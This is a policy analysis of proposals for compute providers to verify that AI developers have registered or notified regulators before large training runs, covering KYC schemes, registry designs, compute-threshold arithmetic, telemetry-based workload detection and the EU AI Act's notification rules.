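# Checking a developer's regulatory registration before supplying compute for a large AI training run

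## What checking registration would involve and who has proposed it

A compute provider is a company that supplies computing power for artificial intelligence, to customers or to its own AI teams. The largest, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are called hyperscalers. Some governments require developers of the largest AI models, or of AI services open to the public, to notify, report to or register with a regulator. Before supplying computing power for a large training run (the computation that produces a model's parameters), a provider would do a status check to find out whether its customer had met that duty. The idea developed in policy papers from 2023 and 2024. It borrows from know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking, which require a business to establish who its customer is before serving it.

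Suppose a developer orders 10,000 AI chips for a month. The provider learns from the order who will pay, how many chips the customer wants and when. Suppose also that the planned run crosses a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law requires the developer to notify a regulator. (Whether 10,000 chips can reach the threshold in a month depends on the chip and on how fully the run uses it.) Before switching on the cluster, the provider asks for proof that the developer has notified the regulator. The developer might send a copy of its notice, a number to look up in a register, or a letter explaining why the duty does not apply. It might also have nothing to send, because the law does not require anything of it yet. This is a bigger problem for the idea than outright refusal, because there is no model to register when the developer places the order.

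### What each kind of registration lets a regulator do

Notification does little more than inform a regulator. The developer reports that it has a model or plans one, and continues without waiting for permission. The regulator can then ask it questions or check whether other rules apply. Registration in the strict sense creates a lasting entry for a company, model or service. Officials can use the entry to find out who is responsible, demand updates, or remove it from the register. Filing (*beian*) is the Chinese procedure in which a company puts an algorithm or AI service on record and receives a number. "Registration" is also a general term for all of these.

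Licensing differs from registration because an activity that needs a licence is unlawful without one, so the regulator can delay a project simply by not deciding. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes licensing, which determines who may engage in an activity, from mandatory standards, which govern how people carry it out and may be enforced only after the product is on sale. A registry requires neither licensing nor mandatory standards.

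If a compute provider finds no registration for a developer, what it can conclude depends on whether the law requires a licence or only a notification. Where the law requires a licence to train, a developer without one is not allowed to train. A missing notification is less conclusive, because the developer may be breaking the law or the notification may not be due yet.

### Two lines of proposals and where they meet

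The status check draws on two bodies of work that developed somewhat separately. Papers on compute providers propose that providers screen their customers, but contain little about registers. Papers on registers propose that governments list models, with whoever uses a finished model responsible for most of the checking.

Microsoft, a hyperscaler, addressed the subject early. In *Governing AI*, its president, Smith (2023), called for a new agency to license highly capable models, and for separate obligations on the operators of the infrastructure where developers build and run them. He adapted banking's know-your-customer rule into KY3C, or "know your cloud, your customer and your content". But by "customer" he meant people and firms gaining access to a model, and "know your cloud" was a duty on the developer, so neither quite describes a provider questioning a developer that wants to rent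 chips.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed checks on customers whose total computation exceeds a threshold, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they already bill. These customers would have to identify the company, its directors and its ultimate owners, and describe broadly what they wanted the computing power for. Providers would watch for customers approaching the threshold and check them before they reached it. The appeal of applying the scheme to cloud computing is that a provider can cut off rented access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip or govern its use once it has left the country.

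Egan and Heim treat checking compliance with AI rules as an extension of their KYC proposal. They suggest that if the US government made the leading companies' voluntary safety commitments compulsory, the KYC process could confirm that a customer complied before it got its chips. They also want providers to verify company details against government registries, but they mean ordinary registries that record which companies exist and who owns them.

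The explicit proposal arrived the following spring. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave compute providers four roles:

- **Securing:** protecting model weights, data and other property from theft.
- **Record keeping:** retaining information about who used how much computing power.
- **Verifying:** checking customers' identities and activities, including whether they have met mandatory reporting duties above a training threshold.
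- **Enforcing:** restricting access, for instance for a customer that lacks a required developer's licence.

At the end of their discussion of verification, they briefly suggest that a provider could ask a developer to prove it had notified the government of a training run above the reporting threshold before letting it use the chips. Their case study was US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report their own large runs but specified no way to verify the reports, a gap that a provider's check would fill.

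Heim and colleagues describe their work as a conceptual model, not a blueprint ready for use. Governments would still have to write formal rules on when a developer may have computing power at a given scale, open channels between providers and regulators, and settle who has authority over what. Another problem is that much of the most advanced training happens where the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, so the provider would in effect be checking its own registration or a close partner's. Heim and colleagues would treat internal use like any customer's use. They accept that these providers and developers have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, so they also want outside scrutiny and perhaps a whistleblower scheme.

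The work on registers starts with *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023). It proposed that developers of models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, should disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The office would have to keep trade secrets confidential, but other information could be made public, and developers would keep the models themselves. To enforce registration, the proposal would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Users, customers and service providers could then ask a developer for evidence of registration.

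A cloud company that hosts a finished model is clearly one of those service providers. A company that rents out chips for training fits the description less well, because the ban covers deployment and use, which come after training.

This mismatch is explicit in the fuller 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield and worked with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. Developers would report a qualifying model before the public gains access to it. McKernon and colleagues considered earlier registration but decided against it for now, because a developer cannot yet say how capable the model is or how much computation the later stages will take, and many models go through rounds of development but are never released. They concede that a model can do harm before release, through theft or loss of control in testing, and that US drug rules require registration before clinical trials begin. In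 the long term, they want governments to see into development too.

Under that design, the developer with 10,000 chips on order would have no registration to show and would not have broken any rule. The check would work later, when the developer asks the same provider to host the finished model. For the check to be useful at the time of training, a register would have to accept entries for planned runs, with estimates instead of measured figures.

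### Visibility and safety

The argument for registration is that it would help identify the developers who avoid it. Hadfield and colleagues would make the duty so light, and protect the disclosures so well, that a developer with honest intentions would have little reason to refuse. They acknowledge that most or all of those who comply will mean no harm, but argue that anyone who avoids so small a duty merits a closer look from law enforcement.

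A register lists only the developers that registered, so someone needs another way to find those that did not. Compute providers encounter them in the ordinary course of business, because a developer without its own data centre has to get compute from someone else. This seems to me the best reason for having compute providers do the check, as Heim and colleagues propose, though it would do nothing about developers who own their chips and would be of limited use against those who split an order among several providers.

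The standard objection is that a registered developer may still build something dangerous. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) judge any AI rule by whether compliance is feasible and whether it would reduce the harm at a feasible cost. They doubt that the criteria for registration track risk, because much smaller models can predict new toxic compounds just as well as large language models, and a rule aimed at the large ones may miss the harm that prompted it. Egan and Heim concede that their own threshold has the same weakness. But the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Cuéllar co-authored both the 2023 case for a registry and the 2024 critique, and Guha and colleagues allow that registration may reduce the gap between what developers and governments know.

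Defenders reply that they never offered registration as a certificate of safety. Hadfield and colleagues attach no other substantive requirements to it at this stage. McKernon and colleagues advise against building standards or licences into a registry, because safety evaluations are too immature to enforce with confidence. This is a good reply, but it limits what a provider can conclude from a registry entry. McKernon and colleagues make this less clear when they suggest a "stamp of approval" for registered models, similar to the padlock in web browsers, which shows that a connection is encrypted but also appears on many fraudulent sites.

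### Four questions for any scheme

A provider that wants to check a customer against a registration scheme needs to know what goes on the register and by when, who can see the entry, and what the entry proves. A bad answer to any of these questions can make the check useless.

A register may list companies, models or services. A company's entry is easy to match to an order for chips, but it contains little information about the particular training run. A model's entry is more specific, but developers train models in families. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer group related versions together and submit a full new entry only when a version exceeds the family's best by some margin, such as 20% in size or training computation. A developer could then truthfully give a registration number for the family even if the planned run had no entry of its own. An entry for a service may have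 no visible link to any training run.

A provider can fairly treat a missing registration as a breach only after the deadline to register has passed. If the law gives a developer until launch, one that hasn't registered when it orders compute may still be complying.

The two registry proposals differ in how clearly they define public access. Hadfield and colleagues would share some information with the public, but they do not say whether that includes a list of registered models. Without such a list, a compute provider would have to rely on whatever the developer hands over. McKernon and colleagues would keep most of the registry confidential but publish a searchable list of registered models, each with its own identifier. That list would be enough for a provider to check registration status, which doesn't require the technical details.

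An entry in the register may prove only that somebody submitted a form, or it may prove that the regulator received the form, examined it, or gave permission. If the provider won't supply chips without an acknowledgement, a slow regulator can delay a run that the law never required it to approve, and notification starts to work like a licence. Proper licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear criteria for eligibility or evaluation, which would take months or years to set up, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. A notification scheme can begin without them, so a developer waiting for its acknowledgement may have no criteria to meet and no decision to appeal.

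### Whether the law already requires a check

It is unclear whether any current law requires a developer to be registered before a provider can supply it with training compute. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues found no explicit US authority requiring a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be used maliciously, and existing powers did not cover risks from domestic models. That September, McKernon and colleagues surveyed registries in New York City, China, the EU and the US. These registries placed duties on developers or city agencies, and the survey mentions none on compute providers.

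US federal policy has since moved further away from mandatory requirements. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order expressly bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. It does not settle what state, European or Chinese rules may require.

A provider can check registration even if no law requires it to. Heim and colleagues note that it can write conditions on AI development into its terms of service and enforce them itself. A provider that does this alone risks losing business, because a developer that objects to the check can take its order for 10,000 chips to a competitor that does not require one.

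## Which training runs a compute provider could check

Laws with compute thresholds concern a small number of very large training runs, so a provider has no reason to ask most of its customers about registration. It first has to work out which orders could contain such a run, and each order includes most of the information needed for a rough estimate.

### How much computation an order can buy

The unit of measurement is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes, while the speed of a chip is the number it can perform each second (FLOP/s). Four quantities multiplied together give the total:

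*training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds*

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. In practice it is well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2023, has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. This is the "dense" figure. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, and a provider that used it by mistake would double its estimate of a run's compute. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the revoked US order, takes 292 days on the same chips, or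 29 days on 100,000 of them.

A developer that orders 10,000 H100s for 30 days ends up almost exactly at the EU threshold. Its run crosses it at 39% utilisation but not at 38%.

Newer chips reach a given amount of computation much sooner. The research organisation Epoch AI counts one GPU (the type of chip Nvidia makes for AI) in Nvidia's GB200 systems as about 2.53 H100s (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026) and Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). An H100 can also perform twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, with some loss of accuracy. The table applies the formula to a run of 10^25 FLOP, assuming that the GB200's advantage is the same at both precisions and that the law counts 8-bit operations like any others.

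| Chip and precision | Utilisation | Chip-hours | Days on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 30% | 9.4 million | 39 |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 7.0 million | 29 |
| H100, 16-bit | 50% | 5.6 million | 23 |
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | 3.5 million | 15 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 40% | 2.8 million | 12 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 40% | 1.4 million | 6 |

The number of chip-hours varies almost sevenfold. The provider knows which chips it is supplying, but it won't normally know the precision, and it has to guess the utilisation until the run is under way. Lower precision saves less time than one would expect from the table, because faster arithmetic leaves the chips waiting longer for data, which lowers utilisation.

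These estimates are easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation, but the formula gives about 38,000. A provider that checked only customers using at least 60,000 chips could miss a run more than 50% over the threshold.

A run of 10^25 FLOP is also fairly cheap by industry standards. Its 7 million chip-hours would cost $14 million at $2 per H100-hour, a price Epoch AI uses in some of its estimates. Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to affect customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, which fits a threshold of 10^26 FLOP much better than one of 10^25. More companies can afford to cross the lower threshold.

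### What should trigger a check

A provider could start a check when a customer orders enough capacity to cross a threshold, has used enough computation, or says it plans to train a large model.

The main advantage of using capacity is that the provider knows it before switching anything on. According to Heim and colleagues, the figures come from ordinary billing data, which customers would find very difficult or impossible to alter. But capacity is only an upper limit on how much computation the customer can do. To be sure of missing no large training run, a provider would have to assume 8-bit arithmetic and perfect utilisation, which would put 10,000 H100s at 10^25 FLOP in six days. Almost any lease of that size would therefore trigger a check, whatever the customer wanted the chips for.

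Leased capacity can be a misleading sign of a large training run. In May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, leased the whole of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with over 220,000 GPUs, from Elon Musk's company SpaceX. By Epoch AI's count, this is equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in roughly 25 hours at 40% utilisation. But Anthropic presented the lease as a way to serve more users and raised their usage limits as part of the deal, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*. If that is how it uses the chips, a check based on capacity would have flagged the lease even though it involved no training run.

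Measured use is more accurate. A provider can read counters on the chips, track the flow of data to and from their memory, or estimate activity from the chips' power draw. But these measurements arrive after the provider has supplied the compute. The provider could set an alert at half the threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs working in 8-bit at 40% utilisation would reach it in 14 hours, so the alert would give seven hours' notice. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the notice would be nearly three days. The notice will shrink as clusters grow, and Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024.

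Measured use can also overstate the size of a run. A customer that has used 10^25 FLOP in a month may have trained one large model, trained twenty small ones or answered a great many user questions. Unless the provider can separate these jobs, the total is only an upper limit on the size of any one run, although a tighter one than capacity.

The customer's declaration is the only one of these triggers that concerns a particular model. It is available early, costs almost nothing and can include information the provider cannot measure, such as how much computation the developer has already used elsewhere. However, the customer can lie or change its plans after making an honest declaration. Anthropic's IPO prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A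 developer that runs its compute this way could honestly declare in May that a cluster was for serving users, then train a model on it in September.

The three triggers work better together than separately. The provider can use capacity to choose which customers to ask, settle most cases from their declarations, and measure use to check whether the declarations are still true. Heim and colleagues outline a similar process, in which the provider lists the configurations on which a customer could efficiently train a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time). It verifies the identity of anyone who wants such a configuration, collects a declaration of the intended use, and compares the declaration with automated measurements. If the measurements are unclear, it investigates further.

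But the largest developers do not place a new order for each run. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). A check at signing would come years before the developer had planned most of its runs. The contract would have to require such customers to declare each run above the threshold before it starts, and the provider would check registration then.

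### Telling training from other work

Compute thresholds for training do not count inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. To check a customer's declaration, a provider therefore needs to tell training from inference, preferably without looking at the customer's code or data.

Billing records provide a few clues: the number and type of chips, the hours of use, and whether a fast network connects the chips. In 2024, Heim and colleagues could reasonably treat an order for tens of thousands of connected chips as a sign of large-scale training. The Colossus 1 lease suggests that this sign is now weaker, because serving users now takes clusters of the same size. The cluster's design may be a better clue. Tom's Hardware, in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used to train Grok*, suggests that Colossus 1's mixture of GPU types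 made it poorly suited to training SpaceX's own models, which may be a key reason SpaceX leased it out.

Basic hardware data is more informative. Large-scale training tends to keep every chip busy at a steady rate, with regular patterns of traffic among the chips and little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues held six interviews with compute providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often already collect this sort of data to improve their services. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists much the same signs and suggests measuring activity at network switches as well as chips.

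It is unclear how reliably a provider could identify training runs from these signs. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that had distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using data from over 3,000 jobs, but doubted that the result would carry over to a commercial data centre. The researchers in these studies had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5% may also be too high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. There was also little evidence about detecting customers who disguise their work. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari wrote that nobody had tested this systematically.

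Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded nine basic readings from Nvidia GPUs once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the customer's model or data. Their 1,404 recordings covered training, inference and other work, such as scientific computing and video processing. A classifier built from these recordings was 98.2% accurate at distinguishing training from other jobs, and wrongly flagged about 3% of other jobs as training.

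They then spent five rounds disguising training jobs and improving the classifier in response. The classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy on kinds of disguise that were new to it, but its accuracy on the hardest kinds ranged from 43% to 87%. This is encouraging for a provider that needs a first screen, but it isn't good enough as proof, because a customer with a strong reason to hide a run would choose one of the hard disguises.

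The experiments were also far smaller than a 10^25 FLOP training run, which takes about 7 million GPU-hours on H100s. They took about 117 GPU-hours in total, and no job used more than eight data-centre GPUs. Detection might work better or worse at full scale. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of the training jobs that used several GPUs, which is a reason to expect that large runs are harder to hide, but nobody has shown this on a cluster of 10,000 chips.

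Another recent test, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), measured electrical current instead of relying on readings from the chip's own software. It found that training stayed distinct from inference in the configurations studied, because the step that updates the model leaves a recognisable mark. That mark could remain visible even with inference going on around it. This method would help where a provider or regulator does not trust the chip's software readings, but somebody would have to install and protect the sensors.

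How much error is acceptable depends on who is using the classifier and what they do when it flags a job. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for hidden training would want to catch every run and would accept more false alarms, while a provider would probably prefer to avoid flagging legitimate customers. In a status check, wrongly flagging 3% of a few dozen very large jobs is manageable if the provider responds by asking the customer a question, but far too many if it responds by cutting off the customer's chips.

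A provider may correctly conclude from this data that a job is training, but the data does not show other facts that matter under the law, such as which model the customer is training, whether it is new, or whether the customer has registered it. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it alternates between having a model produce answers, which is inference, and adjusting the model according to how good the answers were. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments do not include it in their categories of ordinary training.

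To verify anything beyond the type and size of a job, a provider would currently need access to the customer's code or data, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable. They hope that "confidential computing", a protected mode on chips such as the H100, will eventually let customers prove particular facts about a job while keeping the rest secret. Until then, the provider has to rely on the customer's word for those details.

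### Why one provider may see only part of a run

A training run of 10^25 FLOP may not appear in full in any one provider's records. Developers have commercial reasons to use several suppliers. The Decoder lists Anthropic's arrangements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Fluidstack alongside the SpaceX lease, and Anthropic uses four makes of chip. If it split the training of one model between two of these suppliers, each would see only part of the run. Ansari considers this the main weakness of relying on provider records, because each provider's records omit computing done at other providers and on chips the developer owns.

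Resellers create a different problem, because the company that operates the chips may not deal with the developer. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX is to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. Google runs a cloud business as well as an AI laboratory, so SpaceX could not tell from the contract alone whether a Google team or one of Google's customers was using the chips. The obvious choice to carry out the check is the company that contracts directly with the developer, since it can ask for a declaration, which the chip operator cannot do.

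A run may also extend over successive contracts. A developer that leases 10,000 H100s for three weeks at 40% utilisation stays below 10^25 FLOP, but if it renews the lease and continues the same run, it passes the threshold about eight days later. A provider that evaluates each contract separately would miss this. The provider can catch it by adding up a customer's recent leases, but not if the customer takes the next lease from another provider.

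Further training of an existing model is probably the hardest case to check. Suppose a developer has already used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and brings it to a new provider for another 10^24. The new job takes 10,000 H100s about three days and looks unremarkable, but it brings the total to 10^25 FLOP. Whether the earlier computation counts is a legal question, on which the EU has its own rules. The provider needs to know the model's history to raise that question.

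Heim and colleagues make two suggestions that would help a little. Providers could record how fast a customer computes as well as the total, since a very fast cluster deserves attention even if the customer leaves before reaching the threshold. They could also look at traffic into and out of the cluster, which may show whether chips elsewhere are taking part in the same run. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist (2025) that regulators could detect runs divided among providers, but this would work only if every provider could recognise training on its own chips. A regulator could then combine the records, which a provider couldn't do because it has no right to see its competitors' records.

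A provider acting alone should ask the developer for the total computation it has used and plans to use on the model, with any provider and on its own chips. If the provider asks only whether this job will exceed 10^25 FLOP, all of the developers described above can truthfully answer no.

### How much frontier training uses an outside provider

Having an outside compute provider check a developer's registration makes sense only if the developer gets its compute from one. Of the five US developers that Epoch AI tracks, two mostly rent their compute and three mostly use chips that their parent companies own. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates in H100-equivalents, with the ranges that it is 90% confident contain the true figures.

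| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Amazon and Google; SpaceX and CoreWeave since 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta, its parent, with a small amount rented |
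| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79) | SpaceX, its parent, with a small amount rented |

OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 2.9 million of 6.1 million, or a little under half. This is the best available estimate of how much frontier compute outside providers supply, but the ranges are wide and the table omits Chinese developers. The table also measures total capacity rather than the capacity used for training. Tom's Hardware calculates that at least 66% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Epoch AI puts research and development at about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. Google and Meta publish nothing comparable, so the share of large training runs that an outside provider could check is unknown.

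The largest sites are similarly mixed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first at about 1,037 megawatts, then SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 and Stargate Abilene in Texas at 824. Amazon supplies New Carlisle to Anthropic, and Oracle supplies Abilene to OpenAI. SpaceX uses Colossus 2 for its own laboratory but has leased part of it to Anthropic. This order could easily be wrong, since Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. It also warns that a data centre can run many jobs at once, so these figures do not measure the size of a training run.

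SpaceX built Colossus for its own models and now rents capacity to its competitors, so an outside provider could check more training runs. Anthropic may move in the opposite direction, since Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that it plans to set up its own data centres. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. This makes a scheme easier to run because fewer companies would have to take part, although two of the five have their own frontier laboratories.

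Even when the provider is a separate company, it is rarely disinterested. Anthropic's prospectus describes its cloud suppliers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and Amazon holds a stake of roughly 9% in the company, according to the Hindustan Times. A supplier with that much invested may not want to delay a run, while one that competes with the developer might welcome a delay. The competing supplier would also learn from the check that a rival was about to train a large model. The provider should therefore learn as little as possible, ideally only whether the developer has met its duty for a run of the planned size.

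### When the provider and the developer are the same company

If Google had to check Google DeepMind's registration, it would be checking part of its own company. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use of compute like any customer's. They chose the term "compute provider" over "cloud provider" partly to include companies such as Meta, which supply computing power mainly to themselves.

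The research team would have to apply to the infrastructure division as a customer does. It would declare the planned size of the run and show its notification to the regulator or explain why it did not need one, and the infrastructure division would keep the record. Because the company can look at its own code, it would not have to infer from power readings whether a job is training, as it might with an outside customer.

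It would also require internal records of compute use that are better than outsiders' estimates. Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI says they divide among frontier AI, cloud customers and other internal uses. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of Google's compute at between one-third and two-thirds. Google presumably knows the actual share, but an infrastructure division that allocates chips to a laboratory in bulk may have no record of individual training runs.

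A company's research and infrastructure divisions answer to the same executives. If the company has decided not to notify the regulator, its infrastructure division is very unlikely to withhold the chips. An internal check could catch a research team that forgot its duty to notify or misjudged the size of its run, but it could not stop a company that meant to break the law. Someone outside the company would have to inspect the records to do that.

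There is still a good reason for the rules to cover a provider's internal teams. SpaceX, for example, supplies compute to Anthropic, Google and its own laboratory. If the rules covered only outside customers, SpaceX would have to delay a competitor's run over a missing document while its own run went ahead without one.

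## Checking a notification under the EU AI Act

If an order is large enough that it could include a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the compute provider can ask whether the developer has notified the European Commission. The EU's AI Act suits this check better than the registry designs of 2023 and 2024 because it can require a developer to notify the Commission before training starts. Confirming the answer is harder because developers submit their notices in confidence, and some may not have to notify the Commission because they do not plan to offer the model in the EU.

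The Act calls the developer the "provider", meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The notification rules in Articles 51 and 52 place no duty on the company that supplies the compute.

### Who has to notify

The duty to notify concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only forecast the weather or play chess normally doesn't count, so its developer could use 10,000 chips for a month and truthfully say that it has no duty to notify.

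Article 51 defines a category of systemic-risk models, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission can change this threshold by a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. The Commission's FAQ still listed 10^25 FLOP in April 2026. A compute provider should look up the current threshold before each check and avoid writing a fixed number into its contracts.

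The European Commission's *Article 52*, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires a developer to notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notification is not a licence, because nothing in the article makes the developer wait for a reply before it starts or continues training.

The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. Under the Commission's guidelines, the notice for a model above the threshold should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the developer arrived at it. A compute provider can compare this estimate with the developer's order. For example, an estimate of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP is consistent with using 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilisation. If the order were for 50,000 chips,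 the developer would have to explain what the other 40,000 were for.

A developer can contest the classification in the notice itself by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer must prove this, and may use forecast benchmark results if the model does not exist yet. It cannot rely on planned safeguards, because the Commission considers that the model still has the risks they are meant to reduce. The extra duties for systemic-risk models continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

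The Commission expects the level of the "most advanced" models to rise, and it considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A developer barely above 10^25 FLOP may therefore find it easier to get an exemption as that level rises. But the developer must still notify the Commission first, so a customer planning a run above the threshold is wrong if it tells the compute provider that its model needs no notification because it is harmless.

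The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It can designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The developer's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision, and after six months the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. A compute provider cannot predict such a decision from the number of chips. The Commission may also designate a model above the threshold if its developer failed to notify, and may fine the developer.

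### Which computation counts

A developer may estimate its compute from the hardware, using the same formula a compute provider would. Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, which is also the assumption behind the table of chip-hours in the previous section.

The total should generally include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment. This leaves out some of the developer's computation but includes some that doesn't look like training. For example, if a developer uses an existing model to write training examples and keeps them private, it must count the computation for all of them, including those it discards. Generating these examples is inference, so a compute provider that used a classifier to separate training from inference would leave it out and could underestimate the run's total.

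Other exclusions lead to the opposite error. The developer need not count safety tests, failed experiments, the generation of synthetic data that anyone can access, or the training of a larger "parent" model whose behaviour the new model learns to copy. It can also leave out operations that the chips repeat to save memory. The provider's measurements would normally include them, so an honest developer may report less computation than the provider measured.

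The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate within 30%, so a developer could report 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that turns out to use 10^25. A compute provider that wants to catch such runs should ask about notification whenever the developer's estimate is above roughly 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Further training and the one-third rule

The developer in the earlier example has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP on a model and wants slightly more than 10^24 from a new compute provider. The Commission's guidelines start a model's lifecycle at its first large training run and treat anything its developer does to it afterwards as work on the same model. The earlier computation therefore counts, so this small job takes the total over the threshold and the developer must notify.

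The result changes if a different company does the extra training, for example on a model it has downloaded. The Commission normally treats that company as the developer of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Here it uses about a ninth, so it normally wouldn't have to notify the Commission, even though the finished model has had the same amount of training. The compute provider therefore needs to know who did the earlier training and how much they did.

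A company that modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the computation that trained the original must notify the Commission, because the modified version also counts as a systemic-risk model. This can apply to a fairly small run. If the company does not know the original's training computation and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform in about ten days. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were so large, and wrote the rule mainly for future ones.

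Developers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this deadline to the model's whole life, so a developer that rents chips to continue training such a model may lawfully have no notice to show.

### When the notice falls due

A developer usually knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. This point appears in one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, and the European Commission bases its timetable on it. The Commission wants developers to estimate the total compute before the first large training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two-week notification period starts then. Otherwise, the developer should keep monitoring its compute use and notify once it learns that the run will exceed the threshold.

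The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission intends to enforce the Act according to them, so they are the sensible basis for a check.

Suppose two developers each lease 10,000 H100s for 30 days and sign three weeks before training starts. Both runs achieve 40% utilisation and reach 10^25 FLOP on day 29. Developer A expected this and estimated 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP when it signed, so its notification deadline is a week before training starts. Developer B expected 35% utilisation, which gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and learns only on day 10 that utilisation is higher, so its deadline is day 24. The table shows each developer's position if the compute provider checks and finds no notice.

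| Time of check | Developer A, which knew at signing | Developer B, which learns on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing, three weeks before the start | Not yet overdue | Not required |
| Start of training | One week overdue | Not required |
| Day 14 | Three weeks overdue | Due within ten days |
| Day 29 | Five weeks overdue | Five days overdue |

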